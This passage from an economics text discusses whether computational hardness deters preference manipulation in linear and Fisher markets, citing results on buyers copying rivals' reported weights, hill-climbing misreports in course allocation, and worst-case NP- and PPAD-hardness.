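If the best manipulation were hard to compute, people might not attempt it, and the price-taking model would still describe their behavior. Li and Tang use a version of this argument for buyers who divide their budgets among auto-bidding sellers, and Bei and colleagues use one for misreported preferences.

Some profitable manipulation requires no optimisation. Adsul and colleagues prove that a buyer in a two-buyer linear market can get their highest equilibrium payoff by copying the other's true weights. In the running market, a near-copy of buyer 2's report gave buyer 1 almost the whole possible gain. If buyer 1 instead reports a blend of three quarters buyer 2's weights and one quarter their own, they get a payoff of 10.64 and about 60% of the possible gain (calculations made for this reference). Adsul and colleagues expect real buyers to report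 such blends, mixing their own tastes with a guess about the other's.

A buyer can also gain by imitating many rivals if they all submit the same report. In the earlier market with 99 identical rivals, a buyer with 1% of the money gains 98% by copying their report. If the rivals' reports differ, a buyer can still improve on a truthful report through small changes. The hill-climbing program that Budish and colleagues ran on course-allocation data found profitable misreports without using a theory of the market.

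The hardness results also concern finding the best deviation, but a manipulator needs only a good one. Finding the best prices is NP-hard for Chaudhury and colleagues' sellers, but in their market without an equilibrium, some seller can always gain by undercutting the rival or returning to a high price. NP-hardness and PPAD-hardness are also worst-case results.

Lack of information is a better deterrent to manipulation for linear buyers in the reporting game, but a much weaker one in the trading post and for Cobb-Douglas buyers.

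Computational difficulty weakens predictions about the effects of manipulation. The welfare guarantees for the reporting game and the trading post hold at Nash equilibria, and buyers who can't find an equilibrium don't necessarily return to truthful reporting. If both buyers in the running example imitate each other, each ends up worse off than in any equilibrium.
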